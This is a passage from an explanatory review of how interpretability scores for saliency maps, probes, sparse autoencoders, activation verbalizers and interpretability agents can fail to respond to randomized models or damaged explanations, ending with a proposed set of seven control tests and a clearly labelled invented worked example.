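The unrelated prompts don't rule out text inversion, because a reader could guess "leaf" from a hint about something that grows on trees. In a second control, Bersia and Gaintseva asked for a hint but forced the reply to be a neutral sentence such as "I understand." Averaged over the five words and two training mixtures, the oracle recovered the word from about 71% of cooperative targets' replies, but from fewer than 2% of strict targets' replies. This is the best evidence in these studies that a verbalizer can convey information that isn't in the text. Unlike the invented names in PersonaQA, the secrets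 were ordinary words already in the oracle's vocabulary, and the prompt gave the target a reason to represent them.

The activations may contain information even when the score is zero. A linear probe identified the secret word from the unrelated-prompt activations at least 98% of the time, although it may have recognised each fine-tuned model by some other trace. Oracles can also learn to omit information. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on the fully specialized cooperative targets, recovery from hints fell to 35% for the word in the oracle's own training target, compared with 71% for other words and 94% for the original oracle. Probes could still find the missing word inside these oracles.

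### Words that appear whatever the target

A verbalizer can also name the right word simply because it uses that word often. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied 20 secret words in each of four language models. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of each fine-tuned version and had a natural language autoencoder generate four descriptions of the difference. They counted a hit if at least one description contained the secret word.

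As a control, they counted how often each word appeared for models with a different secret. These false positives were rare for most words, but for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of cases where the secret was something else, and "song" was also common. So a 40% hit rate for "book" would be no evidence that the autoencoder had found the secret, while the same rate for a word with almost no false positives would be strong evidence.

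Allowing four attempts raises the baseline. If the descriptions were independent, a 12% chance of "book" in each would be enough to give about a 40% chance that at least one contains it (1 − 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.40). "Book" and "song" probably appear because the autoencoder tends to open with a label for the text's genre or format, where either word would fit naturally.

The same control shows whether further training improved the reading of activations or just made certain words more common. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded the autoencoder for naming the secret. On seven held-out Qwen models, correct mentions rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of the wrong secrets mostly stayed below 2%. With a smaller reward, the autoencoder learned to use words such as "secret" and "hint" in nearly every description, whatever the input, so a score that counted only those words would have been almost perfect.

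### Noised evidence for interpretability agents

Language models can also run the experiments themselves. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of circuits that earlier papers had analysed and asked it to work out what each component does. As an agent, it could choose prompts, inspect attention patterns and intervene on activations. A simpler "one-shot" system received a fixed set of results. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the roles in the original paper, and accuracy was the share of components matched to the right role.

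Both systems did fairly well on six circuits, but Claude may have learned the answers from the published papers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 without running any experiments, it listed specific attention heads and their roles. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, it said it didn't recognise the published work but often guessed a similar mechanism.

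To separate memory from evidence, they mixed the tool results for the indirect-object circuit with randomly permuted ones:

noised result = (1 − α) · original result + α · permuted result

Haklay and colleagues tested α at 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, with three runs at each value. Accuracy hardly fell up to 0.7, then dropped substantially for both systems. They conclude that memorization alone can't explain the results. They suggest that accuracy may have held up to 0.7 because Claude relied on memory or because it found the original pattern through the noise.

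An example makes the second explanation plausible. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the correct name in every prompt, and permuting moves that 0.8 to a random word. At α = 0.7, the correct name keeps about 0.24 and the random word gets 0.56. In a single prompt, the random word looks more important. Over ten prompts, the correct name stands out because it gets 0.24 every time, while the random word keeps changing. At α = 0.9, the correct name keeps only 0.08.

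The drop above 0.7 doesn't rule out that Claude relied partly on memory when given clean results. Permuted results are both uninformative and misleading, so they could lead Claude away from an answer it would otherwise have remembered. Withholding the results would show how well Claude scores from memory and guessing. Testing it on unpublished circuits would eliminate memorized answers but not guesses.

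Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published answers. They swap the weights of two attention heads and measure how much the model's predictions change, since heads with the same role should be nearly interchangeable. The score is higher when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. On the indirect-object circuit, random groups scored −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and the published groups scored 0.21. An agent that remembered the published groups would still do well, but researchers can also use this score on circuits that have no published analysis.

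## Why insensitive scores went unnoticed

In each of the eight cases, some scores fell when they should have and others didn't. The table gives a representative test for each case. The last column lists scores that passed, but passing one test doesn't make a score a good measure.

| Test | Scored | Destroyed | Fell little or not at all | Fell clearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Saliency maps, by similarity to the original map | Network weights | Guided Backprop, Guided Grad-CAM | Plain gradient; Grad-CAM on most measures |
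| Selbæk and Hammer | Attributions | Order of the effects in each explanation | Complexity, sparseness, infidelity | Faithfulness correlation, max-sensitivity, R² of the rebuilt predictor |
| Hewitt and Liang | Part-of-speech probes | Real tags | MLP accuracy, 97.3% to 92.8% | Linear accuracy, 97.2% to 71.2% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Neuron descriptions | Correctness of the concept labels | Recall, precision, MAD and accuracy, in at least one of two tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1, IoU |
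| Heap and colleagues | Autoencoder latents | Language model's weights | Fuzzing AUROC, 0.85 to 0.87 | Token entropy in later layers, 0.52 to 0.07 |
| Chanin | Sparse autoencoders | Match between latents and decoder directions | Sparse probing, 0.858 to 0.857 | Causal editing, 0.697 to 0.290 |
| Sutter and colleagues | Causal alignments | Network weights | Non-linear maps, still at 100% | Non-linear maps tested on new names |
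| Li and colleagues; Bersia and Gaintseva | Activation verbalizers | Access to the relevant activations | Factual questions, 0.64 with activations or with text only | Secret words, 93% to 0% |

No single mistake explains the whole fourth column.

### Chance instead of the floor

Many researchers compared scores with chance, when random networks would have scored much higher than chance. The sentiment probes in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* are the clearest example. Probes on every layer of BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer's score was statistically distinguishable from the scores of 100 random networks. The paper calls this a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. The probe measures whether a linear classifier can extract sentiment from the activations, but the claim is that BERT computes sentiment.

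Metrics can give randomized models high scores because random layers preserve much of the structure in the input, as Binder and colleagues showed for images. For text, the best evidence is the control in Heap and colleagues' experiment, where scores dropped to chance when tokens no longer had consistent vectors.

Heap and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of chess models by Karvonen and others, in which autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that chess and language results differ because of the data. Any particular concept is rare in language, so text is already sparse in a way that lines up with meaning, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, isn't necessarily rare.

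A better baseline would not have exposed every fault. In Chanin's experiment, the trained autoencoder beat a random one on sparse probing, but the benchmark still failed to detect that the decoder had been shuffled. Adding extra labels can't lower recall on any data, so input structure doesn't explain why recall failed either.

### Plausible pictures and descriptions

Guided Backprop maps looked right because they traced the object, and viewers expected the network to use the object. *Unifying VXAI* explains that a viewer who trusts a plausible map reaches the right conclusion only if both the network and the explanation method work.

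Researchers often judged explanations by eye. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed papers from 2014 to 2020 and found that 33% of the 312 papers introducing an explanation method evaluated it only with anecdotal evidence, though that share declined over the period. According to *Position*, a paper on genome models, the vast majority of interpretability research in that field uses a single method and reports only isolated successes.

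Inspection can also work better than a score. Bricken and colleagues saw differences between a random and a trained network by reading the latents. Fuzzing scores, which didn't depend on anyone finding the descriptions convincing, later missed much of the difference between random and trained versions of larger networks.

### Scores that use only part of the object

Sparse probing and auto-interpretability use an autoencoder's encoder but not its decoder. Recall uses only the inputs on which a neuron fires, and sparseness depends on the sizes of attributions but not on which features they belong to. Each score measures something correctly, but it is a mistake to draw conclusions from it about the part it leaves out.

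*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* describes a similar problem with fidelity, which it defines as agreement between the model's outputs and the explanation's. Researchers sometimes present fidelity as a test of whether the explanation follows the model's reasoning, but two systems can reach the same outputs in different ways. The review cites a proof by Anders and others that, for any classifier, one can construct another with the same outputs but arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps.

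Interchange interventions don't have this gap, because they act on the network itself, yet non-linear maps still got perfect scores on random networks.

### Rankings and averages

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to compare autoencoder designs, and for that purpose the floor often doesn't matter. If a and b are the amounts that two autoencoders score above the same floor, the floor cancels:

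(floor + a) − (floor + b) = a − b

Subtracting one score from another cancels a shared floor, so scores of 0.86 and 0.84 differ by 0.02 whether or not anyone knows that the floor is 0.74. But a score of 0.86 looks like strong evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's concepts until it is reported as 0.12 above the floor. Korznikov and colleagues write that earlier work took high scores on such benchmarks as evidence of true features. Karvonen and colleagues were more careful about at least one measure, calling the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient". The floor also doesn't cancel if it differs between autoencoders. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that matches a concept by chance, so comparing dictionaries of different sizes on sparse probing can favour the larger one.

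Misreading a ranking as a grade can't account for SCR, which ranked even a perfect autoencoder below some trained ones.

An average score can hide large differences between latents. Suppose 80 latents in a dictionary fire on single tokens and score 0.95, while 20 respond to something more complex and score 0.55. The average is 0.87, the same as for a dictionary in which every latent is moderately complex and scores 0.87. Many latents in Heap and colleagues' random networks probably fired on single tokens.

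Explained variance has a related weakness, because frequent features dominate it. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, where some features were more frequent than others, TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three designs less than 10%, yet all four explained about the same share of the variance.

Averaging had no part in the failure of recall, which didn't fall for a single neuron when Oikarinen and colleagues added labels.

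### Methods that can fit almost anything

Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps could carry out the algorithm themselves, Hewitt and Liang's larger probes could memorize random tags, and verbalizers could answer using information in their own weights. In each case, the researcher might have credited the network with something the method supplied.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces most failures in the field to non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. It distinguishes two sources:

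- Underspecification mainly affects probes, attributions and autoencoders. The data are compatible with many explanations, and the usual remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation.
- Overdetermination mainly affects circuits and other causal methods. The network has several pathways that would each be enough to produce the behaviour, and the remedy is to test more kinds of intervention.

This diagnosis fits flexible methods well but is less helpful elsewhere. If a benchmark doesn't use the decoder, every decoder fits its results equally well, so the decoder is technically non-identifiable. Measuring the decoder solves this. Guided Backprop has a different problem. It is a fixed calculation with nothing to fit, yet its maps changed little when the model's weights were randomized.

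### Insensitive scores can be repeatable

Researchers usually check a score by running it again, which measures noise. An insensitive score can pass this check easily. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on one published autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The table compares the standard deviation of those runs with the effect of shuffling the decoder of a smaller autoencoder:

| Benchmark | Standard deviation over five runs | Intact decoder | Shuffled decoder |
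|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.003 | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.004 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Causal editing | 0.001 | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.008 | 0.208 | −0.002 |

Sparse probing is less noisy than SCR but, unlike SCR, doesn't detect the shuffled decoder. As Chanin points out, even an arbitrary function of the latents would be perfectly repeatable. Averaging over more runs makes a noisy score more precise, but it doesn't help if the score doesn't respond to the perturbation.

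An average score can stay stable even when the scores of individual latents don't. Chanin's average auto-interpretability score barely changed between runs, but van der Ben and colleagues found that using a new sample of passages almost completely changed how individual latents ranked.

### Why early warnings didn't carry over

Adebayo and colleagues published their saliency tests in 2018, and Hewitt and Liang published control tasks for probes in 2019. In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that even the neuron descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates. Similar problems still turned up in newer methods in 2025 and 2026.

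The warning about probes did have a lasting effect on probing work. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark, requires a task with randomized labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of items. The probing experiments in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) include shuffled labels and a classifier that sees only the surface text. These two examples don't show how common the practice is.

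Controls were harder to transfer between methods, partly because different groups developed the methods. Barez and colleagues note that researchers in vision and in language processing studied related questions with similar techniques, but often treated their work as separate fields. The controls also looked different. For example, a fixed random tag for each word suits a probe but has no obvious equivalent for an autoencoder. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* observes that researchers introduced many of these remedies case by case, without recognising them as versions of the same statistical idea.

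Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because Bricken and colleagues did test a random network in 2023. Their result was reassuring, but it came from a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues later found that random networks scored relatively low at Pythia's smallest size and that the gap narrowed in larger models. A check on a small model may therefore have given false confidence about large ones. (Heap and colleagues describe the 2023 comparison as one in which automated scores separated the two networks, but Bricken and colleagues based their conclusion on inspecting the latents.)

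Researchers also disputed some of the warnings. Binder and colleagues argued that randomization tests shouldn't be used to rank saliency methods, and Pimentel and colleagues rejected the reasoning behind control tasks. Someone designing a new metric could reasonably have considered both tests unsettled.

Computing time explains less of why insensitive scores went unnoticed. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end GPU to train each autoencoder, so their frozen baselines took substantial compute, but shuffling a trained decoder requires no training.

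### How often researchers run these checks

The best count comes from *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, which covers 361 papers. It lists five that randomized a model's weights, three of which also randomized the training labels. By comparison, 31 used deletion or insertion, and 62 compared explanations with what experts would expect.

Five in 361 is 1.4%, but this understates how often researchers ran the check when they could have, because the weight test appeared only in 2018 and doesn't suit every kind of explanation in the review. The figures also end in 2020, before most of the methods in the table above existed.

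These rates depend heavily on which papers are counted. The same review found user studies in 22% of papers that introduced a method. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched a much larger database by keyword and found human evaluation in 0.7% of papers.

Apparently no one has counted the randomization checks in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies networks' internal mechanisms. The closest substitute is an audit by Lin and Liu (2026) in *Position* (not the paper on genomes). They chose ten papers on circuits, autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and looked for tests that could have falsified the assumptions behind each paper's causal claims. Three papers had a partial sensitivity analysis, and none had a full test. Half treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating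 the assumptions this requires.

One of the seven is Bricken and colleagues' study, which did compare a trained network with a randomized one, so the audit can't be used to count randomization checks. Lin and Liu also had two people code 30 papers, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would miss any check described only in the body of a paper.

In June 2026, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposed making weight randomization, label randomization and negative controls general practice. A circuit explanation that survives either kind of randomization would fail the paper's minimum standard. The proposal suggests that these checks were not yet routine.

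## A minimum set of tests for an interpretability score

Several of the papers behind the eight cases recommend procedures that researchers can use to make these checks routine, although the procedures don't all test the same thing.

### The published protocols

Korznikov and colleagues give a four-step checklist for anyone proposing a new kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE):

1. Train their three frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE.
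2. Score the new SAE and the baselines on every metric offered as evidence of meaningful features.
3. Use several random seeds where feasible.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately instead of giving one overall verdict.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a procedure for any interpretability method. Under it, researchers state what behaviour they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they allow, how they measure error, and whether their claim is causal or only descriptive. They report how much error their explanation leaves, whether other explanations fit equally well, how much the result varies, and how it compares with null models. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, and studies of what people understand.

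Chanin lists five properties of a good SAE metric. It should track an SAE's true quality where that is known, rise during training, vary little between seeds, show differences between SAEs that are larger than its noise, and rank SAEs the same way under interchangeable settings. Heap and colleagues don't set out a procedure, but they call for routine randomized baselines and for measures of how abstract a latent is.

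All four papers agree that a high score is not enough. Three of them require a comparison with something random. Chanin's five properties don't include such a comparison, though he tested random and shuffled SAEs separately.

The main difference is that Korznikov and colleagues' checklist tests a new SAE, while Chanin's properties test the metric. It makes sense to test the metric first, because if a new SAE fails to beat the frozen baselines, the problem may be the metric rather than the SAE.

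The checklist also doesn't include a minimum gap size, but Chanin's work partly supplies one. If a metric's standard deviation between seeds is s, he calculates that two single-run scores must differ by about 3.93s to be reliably different. For sparse probing with one latent, s is 0.009, so the minimum is 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE beat the frozen decoder by 0.029 on this metric, which would be too little with one run each. They averaged three runs, for which Chanin's formula gives about 2.3s, or 0.020. (He writes 1.6s in the text, which doesn't match the formula.) The gap exceeds 0.020, but the formula covers only scoring noise, and retraining an SAE adds more.

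### Seven tests

The tests below combine these protocols with the experiments from the eight cases. The thresholds are conventions, and researchers should set them before seeing results. Some tests won't apply to a given score. For example, an attribution metric may have no labels to perturb.

| Test | Procedure | Pass rule | Cost | Can mislead if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin the explanation | Shuffle its values; separately, replace them with noise of matching size | The intact version wins in at least 90% of cases for each kind of damage | Rescoring | The researcher tries only one kind of damage |
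| Randomize the model | Replace each weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance, then repeat the whole analysis | The trained model beats the null models at p < 0.05 and by a margin set in advance | A full rerun per null model | The null model doesn't suit the claim |
| Break the labels | Randomize the labels but keep patterns a probe could exploit, such as one label per word | The real score beats the control by a margin set in advance | Retraining the probe | The probe exploits some other pattern |
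| Withhold the evidence | Remove the activations, or take them from an unrelated input | The score falls by a margin set in advance | One more run, or training a text-only version | The activations only repeat the input text |
| Degrade in steps | Damage the explanation by increasing amounts | The average score falls at every step by more than the noise | Rescoring | The steps are too large to represent realistic errors |
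| Score a known-good case | Score an explanation known to be correct | It scores near the maximum, and no worse explanation beats it | Building the case | The case is much simpler than real ones |
| Confirm the invariances | Change the seed, the data sample and the wording | The score changes by less than the differences the researcher wants to interpret | About five rescorings | A stable average hides unstable individual scores |

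The first test needs both kinds of damage because a metric can detect one and miss the other. Infidelity, for example, detected heavy noise but gave permuted explanations better scores than the originals. The test should also damage the explanation, not the data. Selbæk and Hammer point out that noisy data can change what the correct explanation is, so a metric might be marked down even when its scores are right.

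The 90% rule also depends on what counts as a case. Selbæk and Hammer had 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, but only 13 datasets. For statistical tests, they averaged the results within each dataset and counted 13 cases, because splits of one dataset share most of their rows.

The stepwise test compared each damaged explanation with the intact one. A score that dropped at the first step and then stayed flat would still get a perfect result, so it is better to compare neighbouring steps as well.

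A known-good case can be very simple. Selbæk and Hammer found that the standard LIME software stores its coefficients for regression models in two places, and that the more obvious one has the signs reversed, so reading it inverts every explanation. They now fit LIME to a model whose output is known to rise with one feature, and check that that feature's coefficient is positive.

More elaborate cases use synthetic data, and the result may depend on the details of that data. At the standard setting, SCR's correlation with true SAE quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across the versions Chanin tried.

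Invariance tests should vary settings that researchers treat as interchangeable. When Chanin ranked four similar SAEs by sparse probing, the ranking with one latent had a correlation of −0.4 with the ranking with ten. Some instability is easy to reduce. Scoring the same latents in every run, instead of drawing new ones, reduced the standard deviation of the auto-interpretability score from 0.004 to 0.002.

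### Choosing a null model

Each null model removes something different, so the right one depends on the claim:

| Null model | Question |
|---|---|
| Every weight random | Does the score depend on training at all? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Do the trained layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Initial or early checkpoint | Did the property appear after this point in training? |
| Networks trained on other tasks | Is the property specific to this task? |
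| Randomly rotated activations | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |

A paper that compared its probe only with fully random networks could wrongly credit the layers with information that was already in the embeddings. In Pythia, for example, most of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

Training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement, so a gap in score between a trained network and its initial checkpoint might reflect only the difference in size. The re-randomized models that Heap and colleagues used reduce this problem. Making them also requires only the final weights, while an initial checkpoint is available only if the developers saved it, as Pythia's did.

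Patil and colleagues used null networks trained on other equations, and rescaled the positions so that each network received inputs from the range it was trained on. But their 15 trained null networks were three copies for each of five equations, so they provide less independent evidence than networks trained on 15 different equations would.

### Nulls that are too weak or too strong

A weak null makes almost any result look good. For example, every smooth physical quantity passes a test that compares it with its own values shuffled across a grid. The frozen decoder that failed completely on Llama-3-8B was also a weak null. It started from random directions with the same covariance as the activations, as Korznikov and colleagues recommend, and scored 0.500 on one-latent probing. A frozen decoder with uniformly random directions scored 0.685. The trained SAE scored 0.798, so it beat the first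 baseline by 0.298 but the second by only 0.113. Researchers should check that a baseline reconstructs activations reasonably well before they count beating it as a success.

A null is too strong if it still contains what the researcher is looking for. For example, every ordinary linear probe would fail a test against randomly rotated activations, because the probe can rotate its weights to match and get the same accuracy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations among the options that need little compute. They suit claims about single neurons, where the choice of axes matters.

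Random layers can take part in real computation. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhong and Andreas in which transformers learned algorithmic tasks when only their embeddings were trained. Such a network would be a poor null model for a claim about the algorithm. The risk is lower when the embeddings come from the original model, because they were not trained with the random layers.

### Reporting the floor and the excess

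A paper should report the raw score, the floor, and the excess of the score over the floor, and say which null model produced the floor, for example "0.86, floor 0.81, excess 0.05, from 20 fully randomized networks". The raw score isn't enough by itself, because a score of 0.80 with a floor of 0.50 is stronger evidence than a score of 0.90 with a floor of 0.86. The excess isn't enough either, because an excess of 0.05 covers most of the distance to a perfect score of 1 when the floor is 0.94, but only a tenth of it when the floor is 0.50. The raw score also matters to readers who only want to use the result.

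### An invented metric

Suppose a researcher proposes a "pair score" for the latents of an SAE. This metric and its results are invented. A language model writes a description of each latent from passages that activate it. A second model reads the description and two new passages, only one of which activates the latent, and picks the one that fits the description. The score is the share of correct picks, averaged over 200 latents. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

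The SAE scores 0.860. The standard deviation between runs is 0.004, so by Chanin's rule two single-run scores must differ by about 0.016 to count as different. The researcher decides in advance that an excess below 0.10 is too small to support a claim about what the network learned.

| Test | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ruin: swap descriptions between latents, or use random words | 0.510 and 0.500; the intact description wins for 97% and 98% of latents | Pass |
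| Randomize every weight | 20 null models average 0.810, and none reaches 0.860 (p = 0.048) | Fail: excess of 0.050 |
| Randomize the layers, keep the embeddings | 20 null models average 0.850, and six reach 0.860 (p = 0.33) | Fail |
| Break the labels: shuffle which passages count as activating within each type of text, then write new descriptions | 0.660 | Pass: excess of 0.200 |
| Withhold: write descriptions from random passages | 0.520 | Pass |
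| Degrade: broaden each description in three steps | 0.860, 0.855, 0.790, 0.600 | Fail at the first step |
| Known-good: a latent built to fire only on digits, correctly described | 0.995 | Pass |
| Invariances: paraphrase the descriptions, or draw new passages | The average moves by 0.003, but new passages reorder the latents (ICC of 0.30) | Pass for the average, fail for single latents |

The failure at the first step happens because the wrong passages are random. A random passage rarely mentions France, so broadening "French cities" to "French places" hardly matters. The researcher could fix this by choosing wrong passages that mention French rivers or regions.

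The researcher can still claim that the descriptions, on average, predict which passages activate these latents, and do so much better than the type of text alone would allow. That might be enough for someone building a searchable index of latents. The researcher can't claim that the layers learned these concepts, since random layers did about as well. The results also don't show that a description is as narrow as it should be, and one run isn't enough to pick out the most interpretable latents.

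The network scores nearly the same with random layers as with trained ones, but the trained layers may add something the pair score doesn't detect. Comparing the two versions on a second metric would help settle this.

### Objections

A score can fail some of these tests and still be useful. Auto-interpretability scores, for instance, can support claims about when latents fire even though they don't detect a shuffled decoder. A score that fails a test can't support claims that depend on what the test destroyed, but it can still support narrower ones.

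A score can also pass every test and still be wrong. Chanin accepts that even the metrics that did well in his audit may have biases that nobody can measure without knowing a real language model's true features. The tests cover only the kinds of damage someone thought to try, and a metric's designers may choose damage that suits their metric, as Selbæk and Hammer concede their own choice might. A pass would be more convincing if other researchers chose the damage.

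The most practical objection is the amount of compute required. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several nulls need no more than one pass through the network, and 20 null models are enough to reach p < 0.05. That is true for a single test of a method that takes little compute, but the pair score needs a new SAE for each null model. At Korznikov and colleagues' rate of about 12 GPU-hours per SAE, the 40 null models in the example would take 480 GPU-hours.

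Testing many layers takes far more compute. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so a standard correction for 26 tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0019. Reaching that threshold requires at least 519 null models, and training an SAE on every layer of each would take about 162,000 GPU-hours. Comparing the trained model's best layer with the best layer of each null model is a single test, so 20 null models are enough and the total drops to 6,240 GPU-hours. However, a pass then shows only that at least one layer scores better than the null models.

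Researchers can save compute by starting with the tests that require only rescoring, which are ruining an explanation, degrading it in steps and changing the seed. A metric that fails these may need a redesign before anyone runs the tests that require retraining. Running the retraining tests only on a small model also saves compute, but it is riskier because the result may not hold for larger models.
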